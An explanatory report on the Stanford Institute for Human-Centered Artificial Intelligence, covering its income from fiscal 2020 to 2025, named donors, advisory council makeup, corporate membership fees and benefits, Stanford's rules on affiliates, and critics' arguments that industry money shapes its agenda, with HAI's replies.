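# Stanford HAI: funding, advisory council and ties to the technology industry

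## HAI's income, donors and advisory council

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research, teaching and policy institute at Stanford University. Four Stanford academics founded it in 2019: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Christopher Manning, and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former provost of the university. HAI awards research grants to Stanford faculty, runs centers on large AI models and on the digital economy, publishes a yearly statistical report called the AI Index, and trains officials, including congressional staff at a Stanford "boot camp". In May 2026 the university merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, which had its own research centers and a high-performance computing cluster, and kept the HAI name for the combined body. Landay, who had shared the directorship with Li and Etchemendy, became sole director at the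 same time, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*. Etchemendy remains as a senior fellow and adviser. Li co-chairs the advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and also advises the university's current president on AI.

HAI studies the technology industry and advises governments about it, while people and companies from that industry help fund HAI. Critics argue that this distorts its work, and HAI replies that it keeps full independence. The strength of either position depends first on who funds and advises HAI.

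### Six years of accounts

HAI shares Stanford University's charitable status, as it tells prospective donors, and is not a separate charity. It therefore files no tax return of its own, and its annual reports are the main public record of its finances.

HAI had an income of $36,247,137 in fiscal 2025, which ended at the end of August 2025. HAI divides this into $30,265,699 of "gifts and other income" (83.5%), $4,623,323 of endowment payouts (about 13%) and $1,358,114 of sponsored research (about 4%). An endowment payout is the amount made available for spending each year from an invested, permanent gift. Sponsored research is work under a grant or contract with agreed tasks and terms. HAI spent $34,517,087 that year: $12,559,104 on research, $10,537,567 on operations, $7,902,950 on community and programs, and $3,517,466 on faculty fellows and research scholars.

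Stanford HAI's income was half that size five years earlier, in fiscal 2020, when it reported $17,751,049, of which 84% was gifts. The figures for the years between come from its *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022), *Annual Report 2022* (2022), *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

| Fiscal year | Gifts and other income | Endowment payouts | Sponsored research | Cloud credits | Total income | Spending |
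|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.9 | 0.8 | – | 2.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| 2021 | 24.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| 2022 | 56.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 64.9 | 29.3 |
| 2023 | 64.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | – | 77.0 | 20.8 |
| 2024 | 31.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | – | 39.1 | 30.7 |
| 2025 | 30.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | – | 36.2 | 34.5 |

*Millions of dollars, rounded. A dash means that HAI reported no such line.*

The columns are not perfectly comparable. After fiscal 2022, HAI stopped listing cloud credits, the computing time that technology companies donate for research, as a separate line of income, although it distributed $2 million worth in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024. It either included them in gifts or stopped counting them as income. HAI's published spending total for fiscal 2022, $27.3 million, omits a $2 million facilities upgrade that appears in its own list of expenditures; the table includes it. The endowment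 payout for 2023 is four times the previous year's and twice the next year's. The payout from a steadily growing fund would not rise and fall this way, and HAI does not explain the change in its accounts.

Over the six years, HAI reported about $265 million of income and $145 million of spending. About $92 million of the $120 million surplus arose in fiscal 2022 and 2023, most likely because donors paid lump sums for programs that run over several years, though the accounts include no balance sheet to confirm this. By fiscal 2025 the annual surplus had fallen to $1.7 million. Endowment payouts covered only about 13% of that year's spending, so HAI must raise most of its budget each year or draw on what it saved earlier. It depends far more on donors who may or may not give again than on those who have already endowed a professorship and have little left to withhold.

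### What the largest line conceals

In Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), Etchemendy named five intended sources of income: federal research funding, foundations, individual philanthropy, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. He argued that a broad base would keep the institute from depending on any one of them.

HAI's accounts don't show how much individuals, foundations and companies each give. These are three of its five sources of income, but the accounts combine their gifts in one line, which has supplied 84% of HAI's income since fiscal 2020. HAI labelled that line "gifts" in fiscal 2020 and "gifts and other income" from fiscal 2021. It does not say what the other income is, though it may well include fees from corporate members.

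Federal research money would normally be counted as sponsored research, so the US government paid HAI at most about $1.4 million directly in fiscal 2025, under 4% of HAI's income. Professors affiliated with HAI also win federal grants through their own departments, but these figures don't include those grants. Any variety in HAI's funding sources is therefore almost entirely among private donors and companies.

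In its summary of the 2024–25 year, Stanford HAI reported that it had "secured" $22 million through its industry programs for research projects and collaborations. Companies supplied nearly three quarters of HAI's gift income if all of that money arrived during the year and was recorded as gifts, but a much smaller share if the figure counts commitments that run over several years. The published numbers fit both readings, and HAI could clarify the corporate share by adding a row to a table to break down gifts by type of donor.

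According to HAI's reports, income "does not include increases in endowment principal", so a donation to endow a professorship is not counted under gifts, and only its payouts appear as income in later years. American universities commonly pay out around 5% of an endowment annually. At that rate, HAI's $4.6 million payout in fiscal 2025 implies an endowment of roughly $90 million.

### The donors whose names are public

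Many of the largest donors are easy to identify because HAI has put their names on things.

Landay is HAI's Denning Director, a post named for Roberta and Steve Denning. Stanford HAI's *Steve Denning* describes him as chairman of General Atlantic, a private equity firm, and a former chair of Stanford's board of trustees. The Dennings also backed HAI's seed grants, which pay for early and speculative projects, when the program began. Dalio Philanthropies, the giving arm of the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and his family, later took over that support. The program had awarded about $12 million by 2024.

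Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Michelle Yee pay for the Hoffman-Yee grants, the largest that HAI offers. Each interdisciplinary team receives $500,000 to start, and the most successful can win a further $1 million to $2 million over two years. HAI's accounts show about $20.8 million in Hoffman-Yee grants between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025. Faculty reviewers assess the proposals, and a separate panel examines their possible harm to society before HAI releases any money. As HAI describes the procedure, the donors have no part in choosing the projects.

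Two gifts support senior professors. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs HAI's Digital Economy Lab, holds a chair named after Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang and Akiko Yamazaki. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who joined in 2025, holds one named after the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which is itself named after the German owner of the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets. Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* lists both titles. Fellowships for junior faculty are named after Ram Shriram, an early investor in Google, and Vijay Shriram.

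In its 2023 report, Stanford HAI thanked the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for a gift that "helps fund most of the policy and society initiatives". Critics fear industry money most in HAI's policy advice, but the foundation, which is named after a technology publisher, is not a company that sells AI. The Rockefeller Foundation lent its conference center in Bellagio, Italy, for a meeting of scholars and civil society leaders in July 2023.

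For these named gifts, HAI publishes how much the programs pay out but not how much the donors gave. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* asks for $100,000 to fund a single seed project and $1 million to fund a track of projects on a subject such as education or health. It also sets a goal of $30 million to endow the seed program permanently. A donor who gives $1 million can apparently favor a subject, but not a particular project.

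Several of HAI's leaders also hold chairs named after technology entrepreneurs. Landay is the Anand Rajaraman and Venky Harinarayan Professor, and Manning is the Thomas M. Siebel Professor. These chairs come from gifts to Stanford's schools and departments and are separate from HAI's budget. They reflect the whole university's ties to Silicon Valley, but counting them as donations to HAI would overstate the institute's own dependence on the industry.

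### Two rules on naming donors

Etchemendy wrote in 2019 that HAI should be open about its "values, methods and motivations", and he announced that it had published a fundraising policy. HAI made its most concrete commitment to openness in its 2020–21 report, where it said that its website listed all contributions made before the end of August 2021 and that it would update the list every year under the fundraising policy. In its next three annual reports, HAI thanked donors in general terms and did not repeat the commitment.

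Stanford does not name donors without their consent. This is common among American universities, and there are decent reasons for it, since some people give anonymously out of modesty or to avoid requests from other charities. But the practice is in tension with HAI's promise. Even if every entry is accurate, a list of only those who agreed to be named may omit a donor whom outsiders would most want to know about, and readers cannot tell whether it does.

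Stanford is also reticent about gifts that it must report to the federal government. The Stanford Review, a student publication, obtained the university's foreign-funding disclosures from a whistleblower and described them as non-public. Its main example is a gift of at least $3 million in 2025 from a donor in China, for research at the Hoover Institution, a separate policy institute on the campus. The case is not evidence about HAI's donors, but it shows that Stanford can report a donor's name to the government without making it public.

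### The advisory council in 2020

For years, HAI has described its advisory council in the same words, as leaders in "science, civil society, and business" who give expert advice on matters relevant to its mission and programs. The description does not give the council a vote on budgets, appointments or grants. In a 2019 statement, Etchemendy likewise welcomed advice from donors and others but reserved to HAI all decisions on employment, policy recommendations and events. Formally, then, the council only advises. Its members have access to the institute's leaders, and they would exert any influence through persuasion and, in some cases, the prospect of further gifts.

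Stanford HAI printed 25 council names in its 2019–20 report, without affiliations. The table sorts them by the main post each held in 2020.

| Main affiliation in 2020 | Members | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Investment or finance | Jim Breyer (Breyer Capital), Kenneth Chenault (General Catalyst), Steve Denning (General Atlantic), Mellody Hobson (Ariel Investments), Bob King (Peninsula Capital), Heidi Roizen (Threshold Ventures), Stephen Schwarzman (Blackstone), Neil Shen (Sequoia Capital China), Ram Shriram (Sherpalo Ventures), Jerry Yang (AME Cloud Ventures) | 10 |
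| Technology company, current or former | Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott (Microsoft), Mike Schroepfer (Facebook), Marissa Mayer (Lumi Labs, formerly Yahoo), Vishal Sikka (Vianai), Songyee Yoon (NCSoft), Samuel Palmisano (formerly IBM), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google) | 8 |
| Academia | John Hennessy and Condoleezza Rice (Stanford) | 2 |
| Government | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (California Supreme Court) | 1 |
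| Labor | Mary Kay Henry (Service Employees International Union) | 1 |
| Consulting, ethics advice, music | James Manyika (McKinsey), Susan Liautaud (ethics consultancy), Srinija Srinivasan (Loove, a music venture) | 3 |

Eighteen of the 25 council members, or 72%, came from technology or finance. Some of these classifications are debatable, but changing them would not alter the total much. Excluding Palmisano and Schmidt, who no longer ran the companies they were known for, would leave 16. Counting Hennessy, an academic who also chaired the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, under technology would make it 19. Including Reid Hoffman, whom HAI named as the council's chair in its next report, would add one more investor, as he was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock and sat on Microsoft's board.

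Some of the investors also had ties to AI. Shriram was a director of Alphabet, and most of the venture capitalists had money in technology companies. By contrast, the council had one union president and one judge. No member led a consumer, privacy or civil rights group, so the "civil society" in HAI's description refers largely to Henry.

Donors overlapped heavily with advisers. Denning, Hoffman, Shriram and Yang were all on the list of 25. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Advisory Group* also lists Hoffman and Denning as advisers to the lab, whose director holds the Yang and Yamazaki chair. University fundraisers cultivate this overlap because people who advise a program tend to give to it. But it means HAI's distinction between taking a donor's advice and taking a donor's money is between two roles of the same person.

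HAI's second honorary group at the time, the Distinguished Fellows, had a different mix of members. It included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the economist Hal Varian of Google, but also Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, and Helen Nissenbaum, a leading scholar of privacy. HAI could clearly recruit independent academics, but it chose most of its council members from elsewhere.

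### The council and its co-chairs since the merger

Hoffman was still chair in Stanford HAI's report for 2023–24, with Denning and Srinivasan as vice chairs. Hennessy and Li have since taken over as chairs, but Stanford HAI's *Reid Hoffman* still lists him as a member of the advisory council in 2026. Manyika, who was counted as a consultant in 2020, is also a member. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* now lists him as a senior vice president at Google and Alphabet. The council thus includes at least one major donor, Hoffman, and one serving executive of a leading AI developer, Manyika.

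Both co-chairs have ties to the industry. Hennessy became chairman of Alphabet in 2018 and still held that post in 2025. The post carries legal duties to Alphabet's shareholders, and the company is a leading developer of the models that HAI evaluates and advises governments about. Li founded World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Her work for the company overlapped with her time in charge of HAI. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Leadership* listed her as on leave from her professorship but still co-director of the institute, with Landay acting alongside her.

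Stanford University mentioned neither Alphabet nor World Labs when it announced the two appointments. It introduced Hennessy as a former president of the university and co-founder of a scholarship program, and Li as HAI's founding director. Their ties to the two companies are public knowledge, but an institute that asks the public to trust its handling of conflicts of interest could have disclosed them in one more sentence of the announcement.

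Others have moved between HAI and AI companies, or worked for both at once. Michael Sellitto, HAI's deputy director during its early growth, left in June 2022 to become head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, was a distinguished visiting fellow at HAI in 2023–24 while a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. In 2025 he became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

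## What companies pay HAI and what they receive

Companies can support HAI with a gift, a research contract or a membership. Members get the most regular contact with Stanford's researchers, and HAI has sold memberships on several different terms since 2019.

### Founding members, affiliates and tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and IBM were among HAI's first founding corporate members. Google has also taken part. *HAI Founding Members Program*, an undated HAI brochure, lists a price of $5 million a year for three years. Each member can direct $1,155,000 of this a year through a "wallet", a fund for research and other activities at Stanford that match its priorities. HAI has not made clear whether AWS and IBM paid this price at the start.

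In 2022 HAI opened a cheaper Corporate Affiliate Program, now called the Industry Affiliate Program, at $1 million a year. The fee was still high for a Stanford affiliate program. *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (The Stanford Daily, 2019) found that the university's affiliate programs charged between $15,000 and $500,000.

Accenture, which sells consulting and technology services, was the first of these companies to join the industrial affiliates program, in December 2022. McKinsey, Wells Fargo and the software company SAP followed in 2023. Stanford HAI (2024) announced that American Express had joined, followed later that year by Hanwha Life, PwC's US firm, Infosys and AXA. Itaú Unibanco, a Brazilian bank, joined in February 2025. Executives of PepsiCo, LVMH and the Thai financial group SCBX also endorse the program in HAI's *HAI Industrial Affiliates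 Program* (2025). Six of these 13 companies are in finance and four sell consulting or technology services. Most of the 13 buy AI or help others install it, whereas AWS, Google and IBM develop and sell it. Some of the 13 may have left since.

Stanford HAI's *Industry* now lists three membership tiers. Strategic members, who include Itaú, pay $1 million a year and can support particular professors' projects. Impact members pay $350,000 and can support broader research themes. Ecosystem members pay $75,000 for conferences, executive breakfasts and a series of startup events. Members of every tier can nominate speakers for HAI's distinguished lectures. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is listed separately under "other support".

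The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab kept its own affiliate program when it joined HAI in 2025. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates*, members pay $250,000 a year, up from $200,000 in 2019. In April 2026 the lab listed Google, Accenture, McKinsey, OtterAI, UST Global and Evernorth as members. By August it listed only UST Global and Evernorth. Stanford normally requires an affiliate program to have at least two members. HAI may have moved the other four into its own tiers, but neither HAI nor the lab has explained the change.

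In 2024–25, HAI also launched the Self-improving, Efficient and Accelerated Models and Systems (SEAMS) program, whose first members were IBM and Felicis, a venture capital firm. Stanford HAI's *SEAMS Affiliate Program* lists the fee as $500,000 a year, for which members can attend up to two retreats, work with the researchers and receive public recognition. The program's five professors are working on ways to use AI to improve AI, including the chips it runs on, the training of models and the data they learn from. One of them, Percy Liang, also directs HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which evaluates large AI models and their developers. IBM is one of those developers, so its fee supports a group that includes the director of a center that may evaluate its products.

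| Program | Yearly fee | Wallet | Wallet as share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member | $5,000,000 | $1,155,000 | 23% |
| Corporate affiliate, 2022 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
| Industrial affiliate, 2025; Strategic tier, 2026 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| Impact tier, 2026 | $350,000 | $200,000 | 57% |
| Ecosystem tier, 2026 | $75,000 | – | – |
| SEAMS | $500,000 | – | – |
| Stanford AI Lab | $250,000 | – | – |

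*A dash means that the program advertises no wallet.*

Founding members pay the most but can direct the smallest share of their fee. HAI raised the wallet for $1 million members from $400,000 to $550,000 without raising their fee, so the share outside the wallet fell from 60% to 45%.

### A $1 million membership in 2022

Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program General Track* sets out the terms on which the first affiliates joined. A member could spend its $400,000 wallet on "research tokens" of $85,000 each, which support a researcher or project that fits the company's interests. Four tokens would leave $60,000 for other uses.

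The member also received a seat in each of HAI's executive courses, two opportunities to send a visiting scholar, and membership in the Digital Economy Lab's affiliate program. In the first year, it also joined the AI Lab's program, which came with one more token. HAI offered help recruiting students, early access to its industry briefs (short surveys of Stanford research for fields such as health care and finance), and acknowledgement at its major public events.

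Stanford charges affiliate programs 8% of their fees for infrastructure, according to its *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. That would be $80,000 of the $1 million. If the whole charge came out of HAI's remaining $600,000, HAI would have $520,000 left, from which it would have to pay for the courses, events and staff.

The brochure said members could "engage with and learn more about" AI policy through HAI's policy team, whose colleagues train congressional staff and write advice for governments. This gave paying companies regular access to the people who produce the advice, though no right to change it. Few consumer groups could afford $1 million to get access this way. HAI's current list of benefits does not include the policy team.

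Stanford HAI told companies that they could decide how to spend their tokens on projects that suited their "priorities and corporate agendas". By 2025 it described a more gradual process. The company explains what it wants from AI, and HAI looks for suitable researchers. The company and HAI then agree on the scope of each project, measures of success and proposals from particular professors. The company follows the work through check-ins during the year, sees the results at the end, and discusses with HAI whether to renew. A company can influence which projects receive its money, but only among those that professors want to do.

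Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* lists research topics that banks and insurers in the finance track could choose from, with the names of professors who work on each. The topics include "AI Governance and Regulation" and the design and regulation of financial markets, so a bank could help pay for research on how governments should regulate banks. Most of the other topics are technical, including fields relevant to fraud such as cybersecurity, and carry less risk of this conflict of interest.

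### Visiting scholars, company mentors and courses for clients

Members can also spend their wallets on visiting scholars or PhD research. A visiting scholar is an experienced researcher from the company who joins a Stanford professor's project and works under the professor's direction. In the PhD arrangement, a student does advanced research with a mentor from the company and a Stanford professor as adviser. The student gets practical problems to work on and perhaps data, and the company gets to know a possible recruit. The company also gains some influence over what the student learns to find interesting, and rules about publishing results cannot remove that influence.

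Some AI centers at Stanford charge separately for visiting scholars. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, a center within HAI, charges members of its Industry Affiliates Program $75,000 on top of the membership fee for a visiting scholar.

In 2024–25, 475 executives and other leaders from more than 70 companies attended HAI's executive courses, and HAI hosted 75 industry visits to the campus. It also ran two courses abroad for Accenture's clients, in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and in Singapore in July 2025.

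The Abu Dhabi course was for executives in the United Arab Emirates, who received a joint certificate from Stanford and Accenture. Landay, then co-director, taught human-centered AI. Other Stanford researchers covered foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), responsible AI and the risks of generative AI. Industry practitioners added case studies on how companies adopt the technology. The teachers in Singapore included Landay and Russell Wald, HAI's executive director.

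HAI gave Accenture, one of its members, a course to offer clients under Stanford's name, taught in part by HAI's leaders. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and the executives who attended were its customers. This benefit is closer to a commercial partnership than a conference seat or a token for a professor's lab is. The course covers risks as well as opportunities, and executives may well make better decisions after taking it.

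### Cloud credits

Cloud companies also give HAI computing time. In fiscal 2020 HAI counted $2 million in AWS credits as income, 11% of its total, and also began distributing credits from Google. Academic researchers often cannot afford the computing power that modern AI requires, so the credits make some projects possible.

AWS credits can only be spent on AWS services. A research group that stores its data and builds its software there may find it slow and expensive to move when the credits run out, so AWS may gain a paying customer. Students who learn its tools may also keep using them in their next job. Relying on AWS does not, however, give the company any say over the group's findings.

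HAI's tie to cloud companies has weakened. It awarded $373,050 in cloud credit grants in fiscal 2025, less than a fifth of the $2 million in AWS credits it counted in fiscal 2020. The computing cluster that came with Stanford Data Science in the 2026 merger gives researchers another source of computing. Stanford also tells affiliate programs not to reduce fees in return for donations in kind, so a cloud company should not be able to cover its membership fee with donated computing time.

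### More than 50 projects and $22 million

HAI reported that its affiliate program funded more than 50 new research projects in 2024–25, benefiting more than 40 Stanford professors. If each project received one $85,000 token, members supported about $4.3 million of research, nearly twice the $2.3 million HAI awarded in seed grants. The actual figure could be higher or lower because HAI does not publish the size of each award.

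Some of the work is close to members' business. HAI says the program supported a paper by Markus Pelger, one of the professors it advertised to financial companies, on statistical arbitrage, which means trading on temporary differences between the prices of related securities. The program also supported research by Michael Bernstein on AI agents that imitate human behavior and by Diyi Yang on how people and agents work together. Many academics would study these subjects without a sponsor.

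HAI says it "secured" $22 million through industry programs in 2024–25, but its accounts do not show whether this was one year's income or included later commitments. HAI lists the sum separately from the $12.8 million it gave to Stanford researchers.

The $22 million could be close to one year's receipts. At list prices, the 13 affiliates named above would pay $13 million a year, the two SEAMS members $1 million, the three members that came through the AI Lab $750,000 and one founding member $5 million. The total is almost $20 million, and executive courses and company gifts could supply the rest. But this estimate assumes that no member had left and all paid in full, and HAI's income table has no line for industry programs. The $22 million shows that companies are a major source of money for HAI, but it should not be read as income for fiscal 2025.

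### Stanford's limits on members

Stanford University's rules for affiliate programs, *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised in 2019), allow companies to suggest research, but professors choose the topics and the participants. Programs must make their results available to members and the public alike, "in an open and timely manner". Members receive no special rights to intellectual property.

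A company that wants more control can sign a sponsored research contract instead of becoming an affiliate. Stanford University's *For Companies* says the sponsor pays the full direct and indirect costs and typically gets the first right to license any resulting invention or software. An affiliate gives up those rights and pays a much simpler charge for indirect costs.

Under Stanford University's *Guidelines*, programs pool their income, and no company may direct it to a particular professor. A program may itself decide to support a particular professor's lab, as long as it promises the company no set work or "deliverables" and shares the results. A member that pays more than its fee may ask for the extra money to support a named professor or research area, but the program's director decides. HAI's wallet fits these rules only if a member's "choice" of how to spend its tokens is treated as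 a request.

HAI's claim that no outsider sets its research agenda depends on that distinction, which its sales material blurs. Stanford does not allow deliverables, but HAI has promised companies "a measurable return on contribution" and agreement on project scopes and measures of success. It also offers Strategic members "early visibility" into results, although results must be open to all. These promises may mean little more than regular meetings and a preview of unpublished work, which are common in academic research. But they give companies reason to expect more than the rules allow, and they put pressure on staff who want those companies to renew.

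The terms for gifts are stricter. Under Stanford University's *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), a template for company donors, Stanford owns all intellectual property and data that result from the gift. The donor accepts that it gains no "real or perceived influence" over research or teaching, and that any proposal it has seen does not commit the university to the work described. It receives only general reports and needs Stanford's written consent to publicize the gift in a press release. These terms would make it very hard for a company to demand a particular result, though a professor could still guess which results might bring another gift.

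Stanford reviews each affiliate program every year. The program must publish its members' names, its fees and its benefits, and must tell the university which participating professors also advise, consult for or own shares in a member company. Stanford does not require the program to publish those relationships or to reveal which company asked for which project. Pelger's paper on arbitrage is public, but HAI does not say whether a bank requested it.

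## The case against the ties and HAI's reply

HAI's critics argue that it listens mainly to powerful people, that funders influence which questions its researchers ask, that researchers who need industry money and computing may soften their criticism, and that companies gain credibility from Stanford's name. All of this could be true even if no company had dictated a finding and every HAI paper were honest and accurate. Some of these critics wrote about universities in general rather than HAI itself, so their arguments apply to HAI only as far as its circumstances match.

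### HAI's promises of independence

HAI made its main defense in October 2019, six months after its launch, when it published Etchemendy's statement on independence. He began with the public's loss of trust in technology companies, governments and universities, which he thought was partly deserved, and noted that people had paid more attention to "governance and influence" in recent weeks. He named no event, but he probably had in mind, among other things, the scandal at the MIT Media Lab, whose director, Joichi Ito, had resigned the month before over money he took from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito had also financed much of the early academic work on AI ethics, as Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in his group, recounted in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019).

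Etchemendy wrote that HAI "maintains complete intellectual and operational independence" and that no outside entity sets its research agenda or determines the results or their publication. He referred readers to a values statement and a fundraising policy.

In its values statement, *Values*, Stanford HAI promises to stay neutral on policy and says it "does not engage in advocacy", although its researchers may defend whatever positions they like. It also says it accepts no funding that would expose its work to outside interference. HAI promises to protect its researchers' "individual funding relationships", which keeps it from interfering with a professor's other sponsors but suggests that its limits on gifts do not extend to money professors raise themselves.

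Rob Reich, a former associate director of HAI, quoted its fundraising policy in 2024 when a watchdog group asked about his ties to the industry. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, the policy rules out any gift or gift condition that could threaten the "independence, accuracy, or autonomy" of HAI's work or limit what its researchers say. HAI itself decides whether a gift passes this broad test.

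Etchemendy's statement was still on HAI's website in November 2026, and the values statement was there in February 2025. HAI's current description of itself, Stanford HAI's *About*, does not mention the values statement, the fundraising policy, neutrality or independence, though HAI may still follow both the values statement and the policy. HAI now emphasizes openness, meaning publishing research openly, releasing models, software and data, and sharing its teaching. Openness helps outsiders check a finding, but they also need to know who paid for the work and who chose the question.

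### Whose voices HAI hears

Ali Alkhatib, a PhD student in Stanford's human-computer interaction group, criticized HAI within about a week of its opening event in March 2019. He started from an article written for the launch by Landay, a professor in the same group. Landay had imagined an office that notices when a worker slouches or tires and adjusts itself to keep the worker alert. Alkhatib described the same office as it would seem to someone who cannot refuse it. In his version, the employer adjusts the lights to get more work out of people, and software grades them by their eye movements. The technology appeals to those who control it, and Alkhatib thought they were mostly the kind of people HAI had consulted.

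He objected that investors, executives and AI researchers dominated the institute, and that nobody on its board answered to the public. He also questioned the idea of "human-centered AI", arguing that human-centered designers start with a problem and then look for a solution, whereas an institute founded on AI will always find reasons to use it. He wanted HAI to ask those who had declined to join for their reasons, to reconsider leaders with a stake in the spread of AI, and to refuse money from organizations whose existence depends on AI.

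Etchemendy answered that technology companies will drive AI's effects on people most directly, so HAI must represent their views fairly alongside those of their critics. HAI invited both to its launch. HIT Consultant (2019) listed Bill Gates, Reid Hoffman, Jeff Dean of Google and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among the speakers, along with Kate Crawford of New York University, a prominent critic of the industry.

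HAI's reply gives a good reason to invite companies, since researchers who never talk to developers will misunderstand what those developers build. But Alkhatib's main complaint was about who was missing, and a professor who criticizes the industry cannot stand in for a delivery driver managed by an algorithm. The reply also does not justify the makeup of HAI's advisory council, where most members in 2020 came from technology or finance. By then, however, the council included a union president and a judge, so it no longer lacked members who answered to a wider public.

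HAI now talks about research in terms somewhat closer to Alkhatib's. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay called for "community- and society-centered design" and warned against "exporting a Silicon Valley worldview". HAI's choice of advisers has changed less, since both of the council's new co-chairs have ties to AI companies. HAI could meet Alkhatib's most convincing demand, council seats for people who live with AI's effects, without meeting the costliest one, which is to refuse company money.

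### Who chooses the questions

A company can influence a field without changing any study's findings, by funding research on some questions and not others. Ochigame explained how this might work by distinguishing three ways to treat a controversial technology. Governments can let companies follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict the technology by law. Companies generally accept the first two but oppose the third. They therefore have reason to fund research on making a product fairer, but little reason to fund research on whether anyone should use it.

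Facial recognition was the main example. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, all restricted it by law in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Even excellent academic research on reducing bias in facial recognition may help the case for selling it.

Ochigame's evidence came from the MIT Media Lab. The article mentions HAI once, to point out that Li, a former Google vice president, co-directed it. Hoffman is a further link. He and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, supplied most of the money for the AI ethics fund that Ito helped run at MIT and Harvard, and Hoffman later became HAI's best-known donor and chaired its council. These facts make it reasonable to ask whether the same thing happened at HAI, but they do not show that it did.

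Some newer critics are at Stanford itself. In Critical AI's 2026 manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?*, students and faculty argue that money from AI developers, large technology companies and "effective altruist groups" has distorted the debate about AI. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and some fund research on catastrophic risks from AI.) The students and faculty think this money draws attention to speculative catastrophes and away from surveillance, the environmental damage of data centers and the hidden labor behind AI. They criticize Stanford's ties to the industry without singling out HAI.

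In 2019 Ochigame thought industry money favored research on bias and fairness, while in 2026 the Stanford group thought it favored research on superintelligence. Companies' interests may have changed in those seven years. But a critic can attribute almost any research agenda to industry money after the fact, so a fair test would have to specify in advance which questions the funders want to avoid.

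An older case at another Stanford center shows how funding can affect research topics without any order from a donor. A legal document had designated Google's money for research on subjects other than privacy. Jennifer Granick, a director at the center, told reporters that this was not a "specific prohibition", according to Truthout. She said the center had not asked Google to pay for privacy work that year and had other money for its work on consumer privacy. Her explanation answers the charge of censorship, but it also shows how researchers may match topics to funders on their own, and why a center needs other money for topics a funder may dislike.

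HAI replies that no outside entity sets its agenda. Stanford's *Gift Acceptance and Processing* gives this some support, since it allows a donor to restrict a gift to a particular purpose but not to demand deliverables. A company might therefore pay for research on AI in banking and have no right to stop a professor who finds that the technology harms customers. But if no company wants to pay for a study of that harm, the professor needs another source of money to start one.

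The reply is therefore stronger on results and publication than on the agenda. HAI's own appeals to donors weaken the reply further. In January 2025 Stanford HAI told donors that individuals, foundations and corporations had given "deep engagement and generous support" when it was conceived and launched. Companies that were deeply engaged in planning the institute probably influenced its agenda. Stanford HAI (2025) likewise told companies in a brochure about advances in AI techniques "of mutual interest". Research of this kind is easy to fund because professors and companies both want it.

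HAI's support page also asks donors for at least $6 million to endow a senior fellow's post, and lists the subjects it would like new fellows to study: the science of intelligence, technology for health and aging, foundation models, robotics and sustainability. The list doesn't include work, surveillance or regulation, though HAI separately asks for money to study how to govern foundation models. HAI chose these subjects itself, and its leaders might have chosen the same ones without any corporate donors.

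Some of HAI's grants go to work that technology companies might find awkward. In 2022 a team under Michael Bernstein won a Hoffman-Yee grant to study how social media algorithms could take account of society's values. The researchers reordered the feeds of more than 1,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, and are now building tools that would let users control their own feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025). Hoffman, who pays for the grants, co-founded a social network. This is only one project, but it is evidence against the idea that technology donors fund only what suits their business.

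Unrestricted gifts would protect HAI best, because its leaders could spend them on questions that no donor would choose. HAI calls such gifts "essential", but its accounts do not separate them from gifts with a stated purpose.

### Reliance on industry money and computing

Researchers may also hold back because they will need a company's help again. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now heads the Signal Foundation, made a broader version of this argument about computing in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that recent progress in AI owes less to new scientific ideas than to data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to study modern AI must rely on the companies they study. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what academics learned and punished some who dissented.

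Whittaker was writing about universities in general, but she also criticized the launch of HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. The center held a workshop, and Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) discusses outsiders' reactions to the launch. Inviting criticism is useful, but it does not give academics more computing power.

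HAI's leaders largely agree with her about the imbalance. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and almost $200 million in 2023 on Gemini Ultra. A single large model can now cost as much as a university's yearly operating budget.

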